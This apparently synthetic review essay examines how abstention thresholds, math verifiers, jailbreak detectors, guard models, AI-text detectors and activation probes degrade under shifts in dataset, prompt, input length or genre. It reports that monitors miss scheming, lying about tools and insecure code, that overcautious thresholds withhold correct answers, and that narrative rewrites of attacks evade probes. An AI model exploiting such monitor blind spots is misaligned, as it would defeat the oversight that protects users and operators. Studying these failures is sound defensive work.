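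The same stated confidence can also mean different things on different sets of factual questions. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), correct answers had higher average confidence than wrong ones on every set. But correct answers on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, averaged 0.389, while wrong answers on another set averaged 0.426. A system that abstained below 0.4 would therefore withhold a correct MuSiQue answer of average confidence but give a wrong answer of average confidence on the other set.

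### A threshold moved from one question set to another

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) mainly propose setting separate thresholds for groups of questions, but in one experiment in July 2026 they tested a single threshold from one dataset on another.

The experiments used three small models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The score was the negative logarithm of the chosen option's probability, after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one. The threshold had to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of the answers given, with 95% confidence over calibration draws.

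Llama answered 28.8% of the four-option science questions in ARC Challenge when its threshold was calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option college-level questions. It answered 69.5% when the threshold was calibrated on ARC itself. The MMLU-Pro threshold therefore made the system withhold many answers that it could have given within its budget.

This failure came from too much caution, not too many errors, and it made the system much less useful than it could have been. Salem and colleagues give no error rate for the 28.8%, but the threshold calibrated on ARC let through only 6.7% errors on average, and a stricter threshold would keep only the most confident of those answers.

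Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold. Salem and colleagues suggest that these models' scores had shifted further between the datasets. A simpler explanation is that both models got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, so they could not meet the 10% limit even on that dataset. Neither had a usable threshold to transfer, so their results are weak evidence about whether thresholds transfer between datasets.

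The same caution applies to a second pair of datasets, NQ Open and TriviaQA, both made up of factual questions with short answers and no options to choose from. Participation on TriviaQA was zero with a threshold calibrated on NQ Open, and Salem and colleagues conclude that the two datasets are structurally incompatible for transfer. But participation was also zero when they calibrated on as many as 500 labelled examples from TriviaQA itself, so moving the threshold can't be the only cause. Of these results, only Llama's on ARC measures the loss caused by a change of dataset.

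The number of options may explain part of that loss in performance. The chosen option is always the most probable one, so with four options it has a probability of at least 25% and a score of at most 1.39. With ten options, the minimum probability is 10% and the maximum score is 2.30. The formula is identical, but the scores are on different scales. A score of 1.39 on ARC means that the model gives all four options equal probability, while on MMLU-Pro it can mean that the model gives one option a higher probability than each of the other nine.

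### When the threshold is too permissive

That experiment moved a threshold from hard questions to easy ones, because MMLU-Pro is much harder than ARC for these models. Moving a threshold from easy questions to hard ones is more dangerous. Suppose a threshold lets through 80% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, on any task. If the model gets 90% of questions right, 2.7% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it gets only 50% right, 20% of them are wrong. A system with a 10% error limit would be well within it on the first task and at twice the limit on the second, even though the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed the same way on both.

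Salem and colleagues found a similar error rate, 23.3%, among Qwen's answers when they set its threshold on easy ARC questions and applied it to hard ones. They used a different model's scores to determine which questions were hard.

A change of prompt can also push the error rate over budget. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason step by step but kept its old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, even though participation fell from 86.9% to 67.4%. They attribute the rise in errors to more diffuse probabilities under the new prompt. But higher uncertainty scores alone would make a fixed threshold stricter, so Qwen's accuracy or the ranking of its answers by uncertainty must have changed too.

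The same prompt had the opposite effect on the other two models. Llama's error rate fell from 7.7% to 4.3% and Gemma's from 7.3% to 4.8%, and both answered fewer questions than they could have. It would have been hard to predict from the prompt alone which models would become unsafe and which too cautious.

### Mathematics verifiers in law and history

In mathematics, a separate verifier can work much better than the answering model's own confidence. The step verifier that Schirmer and colleagues used caught far more wrong solutions than token probabilities did at a similar false-alarm rate. But developers have trained most such verifiers on mathematics, where people or programs can check the steps.

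Zeng and colleagues tested mathematics verifiers on other subjects in MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. A majority vote picks the most common final answer. A weighted vote counts each solution in proportion to its verifier score, which in this test was the score of its lowest-scoring step. If the verifier scores good reasoning higher than bad, the weighted vote should pick the correct answer more often than the majority vote.

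| Subject | Accuracy with a simple vote | Change with Qwen's verifier | Change with Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 points | +1.73 points |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | +0.67 |

Both verifiers helped in the subjects that involve calculation and did little in philosophy and history. Each subject had about 150 questions, so the gain of 4.80 points is only about seven questions, and gains below one point are too small to distinguish from zero. Math-Shepherd's result in law was not far below its result in mathematics, which is another reason to be cautious about any single row.

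Weighted voting only compares solutions to the same question, whereas a threshold has to work across different questions. A verifier could conceivably be better at comparing across questions, for instance if it gives low scores to all solutions of a hard legal problem. But a verifier that can barely pick the better of two legal arguments is a poor choice for deciding which arguments need a lawyer's attention.

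Training verifiers on more varied data seems to help outside mathematics. Weighted voting gained 7.9% in law with a verifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on many subjects, compared with 1.3% with Qwen's mathematics verifier. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) cite a finding by Molfese and colleagues (2026) that current verifiers are weak outside mathematics, especially at commonsense reasoning. Pisano and Navigli improved results in other subjects by adding about a million reasoning steps from planning puzzles to the training data.

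New training data can change what a score means. In the planning puzzles, a valid move that is not the best one gets a reward of 0.75. A verifier trained to reproduce these rewards will give such a move 0.75, while a verifier trained on right and wrong labels gives 0.75 to a step with an estimated 75% chance of being correct. A score of 0.75 might therefore deserve a check when it comes from the second verifier, but it is harmless from the first.

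The best type of verifier can also differ between subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared verifiers that score every step of a solution with verifiers that judge the solution as a whole. Scoring every step worked better in mathematics, but this advantage disappeared across 14 subjects. There, the most reliable verifier wrote a critique of the whole solution before giving a verdict.

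Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers on those 14 subjects, so this wasn't a failure of transfer from mathematics. They attribute the result partly to noisy labels, which came from another language model, and partly to solution length. Harder problems lead to longer solutions, and the verifier's errors build up over the steps. Step scoring also penalises solutions in which the model makes an error and then corrects it.

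### Uncertainty in fiction

No published experiment appears to set a confidence threshold on mathematics and apply it unchanged to creative writing, although a fuller search might find one. A test of "cross-domain transfer" may use two kinds of question that both have answer keys. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, tests transfer from competition mathematics to factual questions.

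The lack of an answer key is probably one reason for the gap. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes confidence as harder to estimate and check on open-ended tasks.

The closest evidence is a comparison of confidence scores. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* found lower confidence on creative-writing prompts than on school mathematics, so a threshold set on mathematics would probably flag creative text more often. Those flags would be justified only if low-confidence writing is also bad writing.

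Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, compared language models with human authors on stories from *The New Yorker* and from a set of writing workshops. At each point in a story, a model wrote its own next sentence. Sui then used the same model to score how improbable the words were in that sentence and in the author's real one. Across 28 models, the authors' sentences typically scored two to four times as high as the models' own.

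In one *New Yorker* story, the author's next sentence was a plot twist, while the model's was a stock quotation. The twist got the higher uncertainty score, so a safeguard that treated high scores as a warning would have flagged the twist first and accepted the stock quotation.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own choices. As in fiction, human text scored about three times as high as model text in essays and news. But the gap between people and models was about a quarter wider in fiction on a different measure, how much the preceding text helps to predict the next sentence.

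Sui also compared uncertainty with writing quality, as scored by an automated judge trained on experts' preferences. More uncertain passages scored slightly higher, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text. These correlations are very weak, although Sui calls the relationship strong in the paper's conclusion. If uncertainty and quality both roughly follow a bell curve, the more uncertain of two passages is the better one only about 52% to 54% of the time.

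Given this weak relation, a system that abstains when uncertainty is high would withhold slightly better writing on average, and moving the threshold wouldn't change that. In some of Sui's tests, quality did fall again at very high uncertainty, so an extreme score might still indicate gibberish. But the quality of human text peaked at an uncertainty about two standard deviations above the average, far from where a threshold for ordinary use would normally lie.

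Confidence scores can still be useful for the parts of a creative task that have a correct answer. If a model writes five openings for a novel about Waterloo, the characters and scenes can all differ, but every opening should put the battle in 1815. If the openings give three different years, the disagreement is a reason to check the date. To set a threshold for the rest of the novel, someone would first have to decide what counts as a failed story and label examples of it.

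## Safety filters moved from test prompts to real users' prompts

People can usually agree on whether a prompt is harmless, so researchers can set a safety filter's threshold on one collection of harmless prompts and count the false alarms on another. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with jailbreak detectors. In the worst case, a detector set to flag 5% of harmless curated prompts flagged 30.4% of harmless prompts from real users.

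### A threshold from 200 curated prompts

The test covered five detectors on four small open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Four of the detectors read the internal state of the model they protect:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. A prompt gets a high score if its pattern is unusual for a harmless one.
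- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from the same reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the directions in which training on it would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signals related to refusal in the model's hidden states.

The fifth detector is a baseline that reads only the text. It measures perplexity, which is how improbable a language model finds the wording.

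Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots.

On ToxicChat, MTK's realised FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across models, the linear probe's from 12.4% to 19.8%, GradSafe's from 7.8% to 30.4%, and the perplexity baseline's from 12.2% to 17.4%. On each of the two collections, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the FPR budget. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged only 2.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts but also caught only 3.7% of the attacks.

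### Ruling out the small sample

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of these overshoots could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9% if the new prompts were exchangeable with the Dolly prompts. Sixteen of the 20 FPRs on ToxicChat were higher than that.

In a more direct test, MTK was calibrated on subsets of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly set. Its FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. The source of the calibration prompts therefore mattered even without a larger sample, and adding more Dolly prompts would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantile.

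Another possible explanation is that some of the "harmless" prompts from real users were attacks. Removing the WildChat prompts that showed explicit signs of a jailbreak barely changed the results. An automatic system had labeled the remaining prompts harmless, so a few of the apparent false alarms may still have been correct. But thresholds moved between ToxicChat and WildChat stayed closer to their budgets than thresholds from Dolly did, which suggests that the two sets of real prompts share something that Dolly lacks.

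Part of the difference may come from the detectors' reference data. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe. The calibration set excluded these prompts, but other Dolly prompts would still resemble them and get low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity baseline has no reference prompts and still went over budget on all four models. Real users probably also write in more varied ways than the people who compile instruction sets.

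### The cost of a corrected threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts. The table gives the linear probe's results before and after the reset. The false positive rate (FPR) is measured on other ToxicChat prompts, and the detection rate is the average over twelve families of published jailbreaks.

| Model | FPR, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught |
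|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

The new thresholds brought false alarms back within budget or very close to it, but detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The linear probe was no worse than before. It had caught 95.4% of attacks on Llama 2 only because its threshold was low enough to flag a fifth of harmless traffic. Someone who calibrated and tested it on curated prompts alone would have reported 95.4% detection at roughly 5% false alarms, a combination the probe could not achieve on real traffic.

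A busy service might need to block no more than 1% of harmless prompts, since even 5% means blocking one in twenty. At the 1% limit, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model.

These detection rates count attack prompts, many of which would have done no harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 model replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found only 3 contained harm someone could act on. However, the attackers in this test did not try to evade the detectors, as real attackers might.

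### Missing a whole family of attacks

The average detection rate also hides large differences between kinds of attack. With its threshold reset on ToxicChat, MTK on Llama 3 caught 95.6% of one family of attacks and 0.2% of another. Its AUROC on the second family was 0.918, which most people would consider good.

An extreme case shows how this can happen. Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 92% of harmless prompts score below it and 8% above it. A random attack then outranks a random harmless prompt 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. A threshold with a 5% FPR is above the attacks' score, so the detector catches none of them. If the operator lowers the threshold until the FPR passes 8%, the detector catches all of them.

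Real scores are less uniform, but the attack family that MTK missed came close to this pattern. On Llama 2, a small rise in the FPR was enough to catch every attack in this family. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the attacks at a 5% FPR. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 63%.

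The prompts in this family all made the same harmful request, so the researchers built a version with 850 different requests. MTK caught only 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, so the lack of variety did not explain the low detection rates. Other detectors and families had the same problem. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

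Adding examples of the missed attacks to the detector can help it catch them but may make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the missed family and then reset the threshold. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. After any such update, an operator has to check every family again.

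### Quoting an email on request

The guardrail tested in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* uses a cruder signal than jailbreak detectors, which classify prompts by their apparent purpose. It scores how closely an AI agent's email reply matches the wording of the emails that the agent has read. This protects against attacks in which someone plants an instruction in an email, hoping that the agent will copy it into a reply to another agent.

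The trouble is that users often want an agent to copy text. The study gave two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, four kinds of legitimate task, with 48 replies per task from each model. No source email contained a planted instruction, so every alarm was false. At the guardrail's default threshold, the FPR depended almost entirely on the task:

| Legitimate task | FPR on Luna's replies | FPR on Sol's replies |
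|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a message | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrase an email | 4% | 4% |
| Quote an email word for word | 77% | 100% |
| Reuse an email as a template | 65% | 100% |

The guardrail flagged fewer of Luna's replies than Sol's because Luna did the work less well. Luna fully completed only 30 of its 96 quotation and template tasks, while Sol completed 93. The guardrail flagged every reply from either model that fully completed its task.

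Sol's overall false positive rate was 51%, but half of the test consisted of quotation and template tasks. If these made up a tenth of an office's traffic, the same guardrail would have a false positive rate of about 12%.

A stricter threshold, which flagged none of the calibration replies, seemed to fix this, but the false alarms returned on new tasks. In an earlier run, where the calibration and test requests shared templates, the stricter threshold had raised no false alarms on the test replies. It therefore stayed within the false-alarm budget only when the tasks stayed the same. Even in the earlier run, though, it was useless as a defence, because it missed all 13 replies that passed on a working instruction.

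Better calibration can't fully solve this problem, because text overlap doesn't show whether the user has permission to copy. The study includes 64 pairs of cases in which the conversation and the reply are identical, but the company's policy allows the reply in one case and forbids it in the other. A filter that reads only the conversation must give both cases the same verdict, so it gets one wrong.

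### Guard models and failures they have not seen

WildGuard's many false alarms on difficult harmless prompts, described earlier, are evidence that guard models don't always adapt to new tasks better than a measure of text overlap, even though they learn what counts as harmful from labelled conversations. A change of task can also cause a guard model to miss harm.

It is hard to test a commercial guard model on unfamiliar failures, because its developers have probably trained it on most known ones. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard model for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations and kept it there for every test. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught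 by their guard model, which is based on Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, they combined the guard model's score with two measures of how unusual a conversation is, with the threshold again flagging 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | Guard model plus unusualness |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
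| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The guard model did fairly well when the new failure looked like hostile or manipulative conversation, which was close to its training data. It caught almost nothing in the three sets on code and tool use, where the harm depends on what a program does or whether a claim about a tool is true. The 38.8% average that Feng and colleagues report includes the familiar harm. The average for the seven new kinds alone is 31.3%, and adding the measures of unusualness raises it to 39.2%.

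More varied training data helped detect only some of the failures. The team trained guard models on six of the seven new failures and tested them on the seventh. This clearly improved the detection of hidden tool use and scheming, but for most of the other failures it did little better than combining the alarms of several models, each trained on one extra kind of failure.

The only test of false alarms on unfamiliar traffic used harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. When Feng and colleagues added a single measure of unusualness, the distance of a conversation's activations from those of the training data, the monitor flagged 98.4%, although both monitors had the same nominal false positive rate of 1%. Giving the distance measure 20 harmless Swahili conversations as examples cut the rate to 7.6%. The guard model's result is weak evidence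 that it works in Swahili, because the benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations. A guard model that gave everything in Swahili a low score would get the same result.

### AI-written stories, news and essays

None of those seven failure sets is about fiction or role-play. Detectors of AI-written text, a different kind of filter, give a better measure of how much a change of genre can affect results. They score how likely it is that a machine wrote a passage, and a school or publisher acts when the score passes a threshold. A false positive is a person's writing that the detector attributes to a machine.

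Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a standard text classifier on nine of the ten domains in MAGE, a large collection of human and machine writing, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught 58.8% of machine-written texts on average, compared with 80.1% when its training data covered every domain.

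In the two domains made up of stories, the classifier caught 37.4% of machine-written texts (ROCStories) and 55.2% (Reddit's WritingPrompts forum). Both rates are below average, but the lowest, 27.4%, was for XSum news articles, and the highest, 86.6%, was for arguments from an online debating forum. The results therefore don't suggest that fiction is uniquely difficult. They also don't show whether the classifier missed texts because a genre was unfamiliar or because that genre is hard to classify even with training.

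These figures are optimistic in one respect, because each 1% FPR required a new threshold based on human texts from the new domain. Across the ten tests, a school using a fixed threshold of 0.95 would have wrongly flagged 60.4% of the human texts, because the classifier gave them at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. The average AUROC was still 0.934 because machine-written texts usually scored even closer to 1 than the human ones.

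Shen and colleagues partly repaired the classifier with ten human-written and ten machine-written examples from each new domain. They used the examples to adapt a second classifier and combined its scores with those of the first. Average detection at a 1% false positive rate rose to 69.0%. Detection reached 83.2% for the WritingPrompts stories but only 53.2% for ROCStories.

Performance fell further when the shift was larger. A classifier trained on peer reviews of scientific papers caught 99.9% of machine-written peer reviews at a 1% FPR, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE. Another classifier kept an AUROC of 0.920 on academic writing from a new source but caught only 4.2% at a 1% FPR. The jailbreak tests also combined a high AUROC with a low detection rate.

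A threshold can also fail when the genre stays the same. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained AI-text detectors on six kinds of text, including student essays and creative writing, and then simulated a deployment on student essays from other sources. Among the detectors trained with the usual objective, the one with the lowest false positive rate flagged 91.41% of the human-written essays and 85.72% of the AI-written ones.

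A second group of detectors was trained on the same data, but with an objective that focuses on ranking machine-written texts above the highest-scoring human ones. The best of these had an FPR of 0.66% and caught 84.16% of machine-written texts. The first kind of detector had done slightly better on student essays from the original dataset. An operator who chose between them on the original test set would have picked the one that failed on the new texts, even knowing that those were also student essays.

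### The case for near-perfect transfer

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic results in *Trust The Typical*. Their filter, T3, learns only from safe prompts and gives a high score to any prompt unlike them. They trained it on 40,000 general English prompts and tested it on harmful prompts from five specialised areas. Its AUROC was above 0.99 for code, education and human resources, about 0.98 for cybersecurity and 0.96 for social media.

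Guard models did much worse on the same five areas. A small version of Llama Guard had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87, even when the researchers used its probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. T3 is therefore good evidence that some filters rank harmful prompts well even when the prompts are very different from their training data.

Ganguly and colleagues' results don't show whether T3's threshold also transfers. Besides AUROC, they report the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. For one version of T3, it was 0.95% for code and 14.85% for social media. They write that they did not tune thresholds for each benchmark, but calculating this FPR requires a new threshold for each one, set using the labels of its harmful prompts. An operator doesn't have those labels for a new kind of traffic.

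The harmless prompts in these tests also came from the general collection, not from the five areas. The 0.95% for code means that T3 rarely confuses harmful requests about code with everyday instructions. It does not measure how often T3 would flag a programmer's harmless request. The general collection includes Dolly, the source of the calibration prompts in the jailbreak study. The detectors in that study went over budget only when the harmless prompts came from real users, so a test with curated harmless prompts would have missed the problem.

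T3's design makes a fixed threshold harder to keep. Two of its four measures depend on the distances between the prompts in the test batch, so a prompt's score can change with the other prompts in the batch. Without these two measures, the false positive rate at 95% detection was between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks, compared with less than 2% for the full system. A threshold set on batches that are half harmful might perform differently on real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

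Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to cause mistaken refusals. They trained it on 3,500 of the benchmark's own harmless prompts instead of the general collection. Its false positive rate at 95% detection was still between 22% and 25%. That is a respectable result on difficult prompts, but it doesn't show how well T3 would work on them without retraining.

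T3 also fails when safe and harmful texts look alike. On a dataset whose safe replies contained a lot of profanity, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than chance. Crime fiction might pose a similar problem, since a harmless story and a harmful request can share much of their vocabulary.

Ganguly and colleagues report that when the safe examples are mathematics problems, nearly every method can tell them apart from texts about philosophy, literature or cooking, often with an almost perfect AUROC. This is ideal for a tutoring system that should discuss only mathematics. But if its operator later allows creative writing, the same filter will give harmless stories high scores because they are not mathematics, and a threshold set on mathematics problems will flag nearly all of them.

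## Activation probes on longer inputs, new subjects and agent tasks

Activation probes need very little compute because they read internal states the monitored model has already computed, whereas a guard model has to process the whole conversation again. But a probe's score depends on the length of the input, the subject and the exact version of the model, so a threshold can fail when any of these changes.

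### From token scores to a text score

At each layer, a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. A safeguard needs one score for the whole text, so the probe has to pool the token scores. For a text of n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, the common methods are:

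- Mean pooling takes the average, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n.
- Softmax-weighted pooling, also called attention pooling, takes a weighted average, Σ exp(aⱼ)sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ). The probe learns to compute the attention value aⱼ, and tokens with a high value count for more.
- Maximum pooling takes the highest token score.

The numbers in this example are invented. The scores of ordinary tokens follow N(0,1), and a harmful request contains ten suspicious tokens whose scores follow N(5,1), all independent. Softmax pooling gives each suspicious token 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. An engineer sets each method's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on harmless texts of 100 tokens. At that length, all three methods catch nearly every harmful request. Users then start pasting in whole documents, so the same ten suspicious tokens are now among 10,000 tokens.

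| Pooling | Typical harmful score, 100 tokens | Typical harmful score, 10,000 tokens | Long harmful texts caught | Long harmless texts flagged | Caught after resetting to a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Softmax-weighted | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Maximum | 6.5 | 6.5 | nearly 100% | 63% | nearly 100% |

With mean pooling, the ten tokens raise the score one hundredth as much in the long text as in the short one, while random variation in the mean shrinks only by a factor of ten. The scores of harmful and harmless long texts therefore overlap heavily (AUROC 0.64), and a new threshold barely helps.

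With softmax pooling, the suspicious tokens hold 69% of the weight in the short text but only 2% in the long one. The long text's score therefore drops below the old threshold of 0.23, but it is still well above the scores of harmless long texts, so a lower threshold works.

With maximum pooling, harmful text keeps its score in longer inputs, but false alarms increase because a harmless document has a hundred times as many tokens that might score high by chance. False alarms compound in the same way over repeated checks. Raising the threshold from 3.72 to 4.75 brings the FPR back to 1%, and the probe still catches nearly all harmful text.

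A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window, such as ten neighbouring tokens, and take the highest average. If the ten suspicious tokens are next to each other, the highest average is about 5 however long the document is. A single odd token contributes only a tenth of its score to any window, so it rarely sets off an alarm. The method works less well if the suspicious tokens are scattered.

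### Cyber-misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into these problems with real inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained nearly all the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories.

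The team chose each threshold using two sets of short prompts, one of attacks and one of ordinary requests unrelated to coding. The ordinary short requests in the test, however, were all about coding. Each threshold minimised a weighted error that counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. Because this method sets no nominal FPR, the results show how error rates differ between kinds of input, but not how far any rate exceeded an intended limit.

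The table shows the results for four of the probes. The "maximum" probe was trained with softmax pooling but used maximum pooling in the test. The "rolling" probe took the highest attention-weighted average over windows of ten tokens.

| Test set | Error | Mean | Softmax | Maximum | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding requests | FPR | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.88% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security requests | FPR | 11.41% | 10.07% | 17.45% | 6.71% |
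| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | FPR | 8.20% | 3.28% | 70.49% | 11.48% |
| Long coding requests | FPR | 0.5% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.23% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.35% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Missed | 63.32% | 35.91% | 2.70% | 26.25% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.03% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48% | 2.40% | 0.8% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | Missed | 47.56% | 43.39% | 3.94% | 42.46% |

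As in the invented example, mean and softmax pooling missed most attacks on long inputs, while maximum pooling caught every attack but flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that softmax pooling causes too many alarms on long inputs, but in their results it missed attacks there and raised no false alarms.

The rolling probe largely solved the problem of length. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to search for better programs, found another design that did about as well. It had a 1.72% FPR on long coding requests and missed 4.76% of long attacks. Some other variants of maximum pooling did worse. A probe both trained and used with maximum pooling flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, and a larger version flagged 82.14%.

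The new pooling methods helped much less with the other shifts. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such attacks. A softmax probe trained directly on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks but 29.34% of multi-turn ones.

The threshold may explain part of the multi-turn problem, since it was chosen without any multi-turn conversations. The maximum probe missed only 2.70% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged most of the harmless conversations. One pair of error rates per probe isn't enough to tell whether a better threshold was available. The harmless set also seems small, probably 61 conversations, because all its error rates are multiples of 1/61. The rolling probe's 11.48% would then be seven conversations.

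The shift in the last row is the closest to a change from technical questions to creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as narrative prompts containing the same requests, and the rolling probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, also missed more, with its miss rate rising from 8.58% to 20.65%. Referring only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model gave a lower overall error than using either alone. The test had no matching set of harmless stories, so it isn't clear how many harmless stories a lower threshold would flag.

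These findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. For a developer choosing a pooling method, the evidence on length is strong, because the differences are very large and have a simple explanation. The ordering of the best designs is much less certain, because the team found no statistically significant difference between them.

### New subjects and kinds of text

The Gemini tests changed the form of the input but stayed mostly within cybersecurity and coding. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for malicious prompts on datasets they had not been trained on. Accuracy was above 98% on the original datasets but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on the new ones, to near zero for some combinations of model and dataset.

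Accuracy near zero is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. It can occur if a test set contains only malicious prompts and all of them score below the threshold. The same probe could still rank those prompts above harmless ones, so low accuracy doesn't show whether a new threshold would help. The paper attributes the low accuracy to probes learning superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful, in which case the ranking would often fail too.

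A probe can rank examples poorly on a new dataset even when the subject and the model stay the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe developed on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the school problems in GSM8K, which is too low for any threshold to make it accurate. A probe that used relative representations, which describe each activation by comparison with a fixed set of anchors, reached 0.753.

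How well a probe transfers can also depend on the direction of the transfer. For relative probes for harmful content, transferred to a new model and a new dataset at once, the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.651 from BeaverTails to ToxicChat but 0.796 in the opposite direction. A successful transfer from one task to another is therefore weak evidence that the reverse transfer would work.

These results are about accuracy and ranking. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) directly measured how often a probe's scores exceed a fixed threshold on different kinds of text. Their probe is designed to detect tokens at which a model may be reciting its training data. They set the threshold so that 10% of token positions in the Pile, a large collection of general text, would exceed it, and then counted how many positions exceeded it in other text.

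| Kind of text | Positions above the threshold |
|---|---|
| New text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| Chat instructions | 12.7% |
| Texts of 600 tokens | 11.3% |
| Text with many named entities | 10.7% |
| GSM8K | 5.7% |
| Number-heavy answers | 3.8% |

The share of positions above the threshold held steady on new text from the same source, but it was more than three times as high on chat instructions as on number-heavy answers. If the researchers had set the threshold so that 10% of positions in number-heavy answers exceeded it, the threshold would have been lower, and more than 12.7% of positions in chat instructions would have exceeded it.

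Zhang and colleagues point out that these figures are not false-positive rates, because nobody knows which individual tokens the model was reciting. Some of the difference could come from real differences in memorisation. The figures also count positions, not whole texts, so they don't directly measure how often a filter would block answers.

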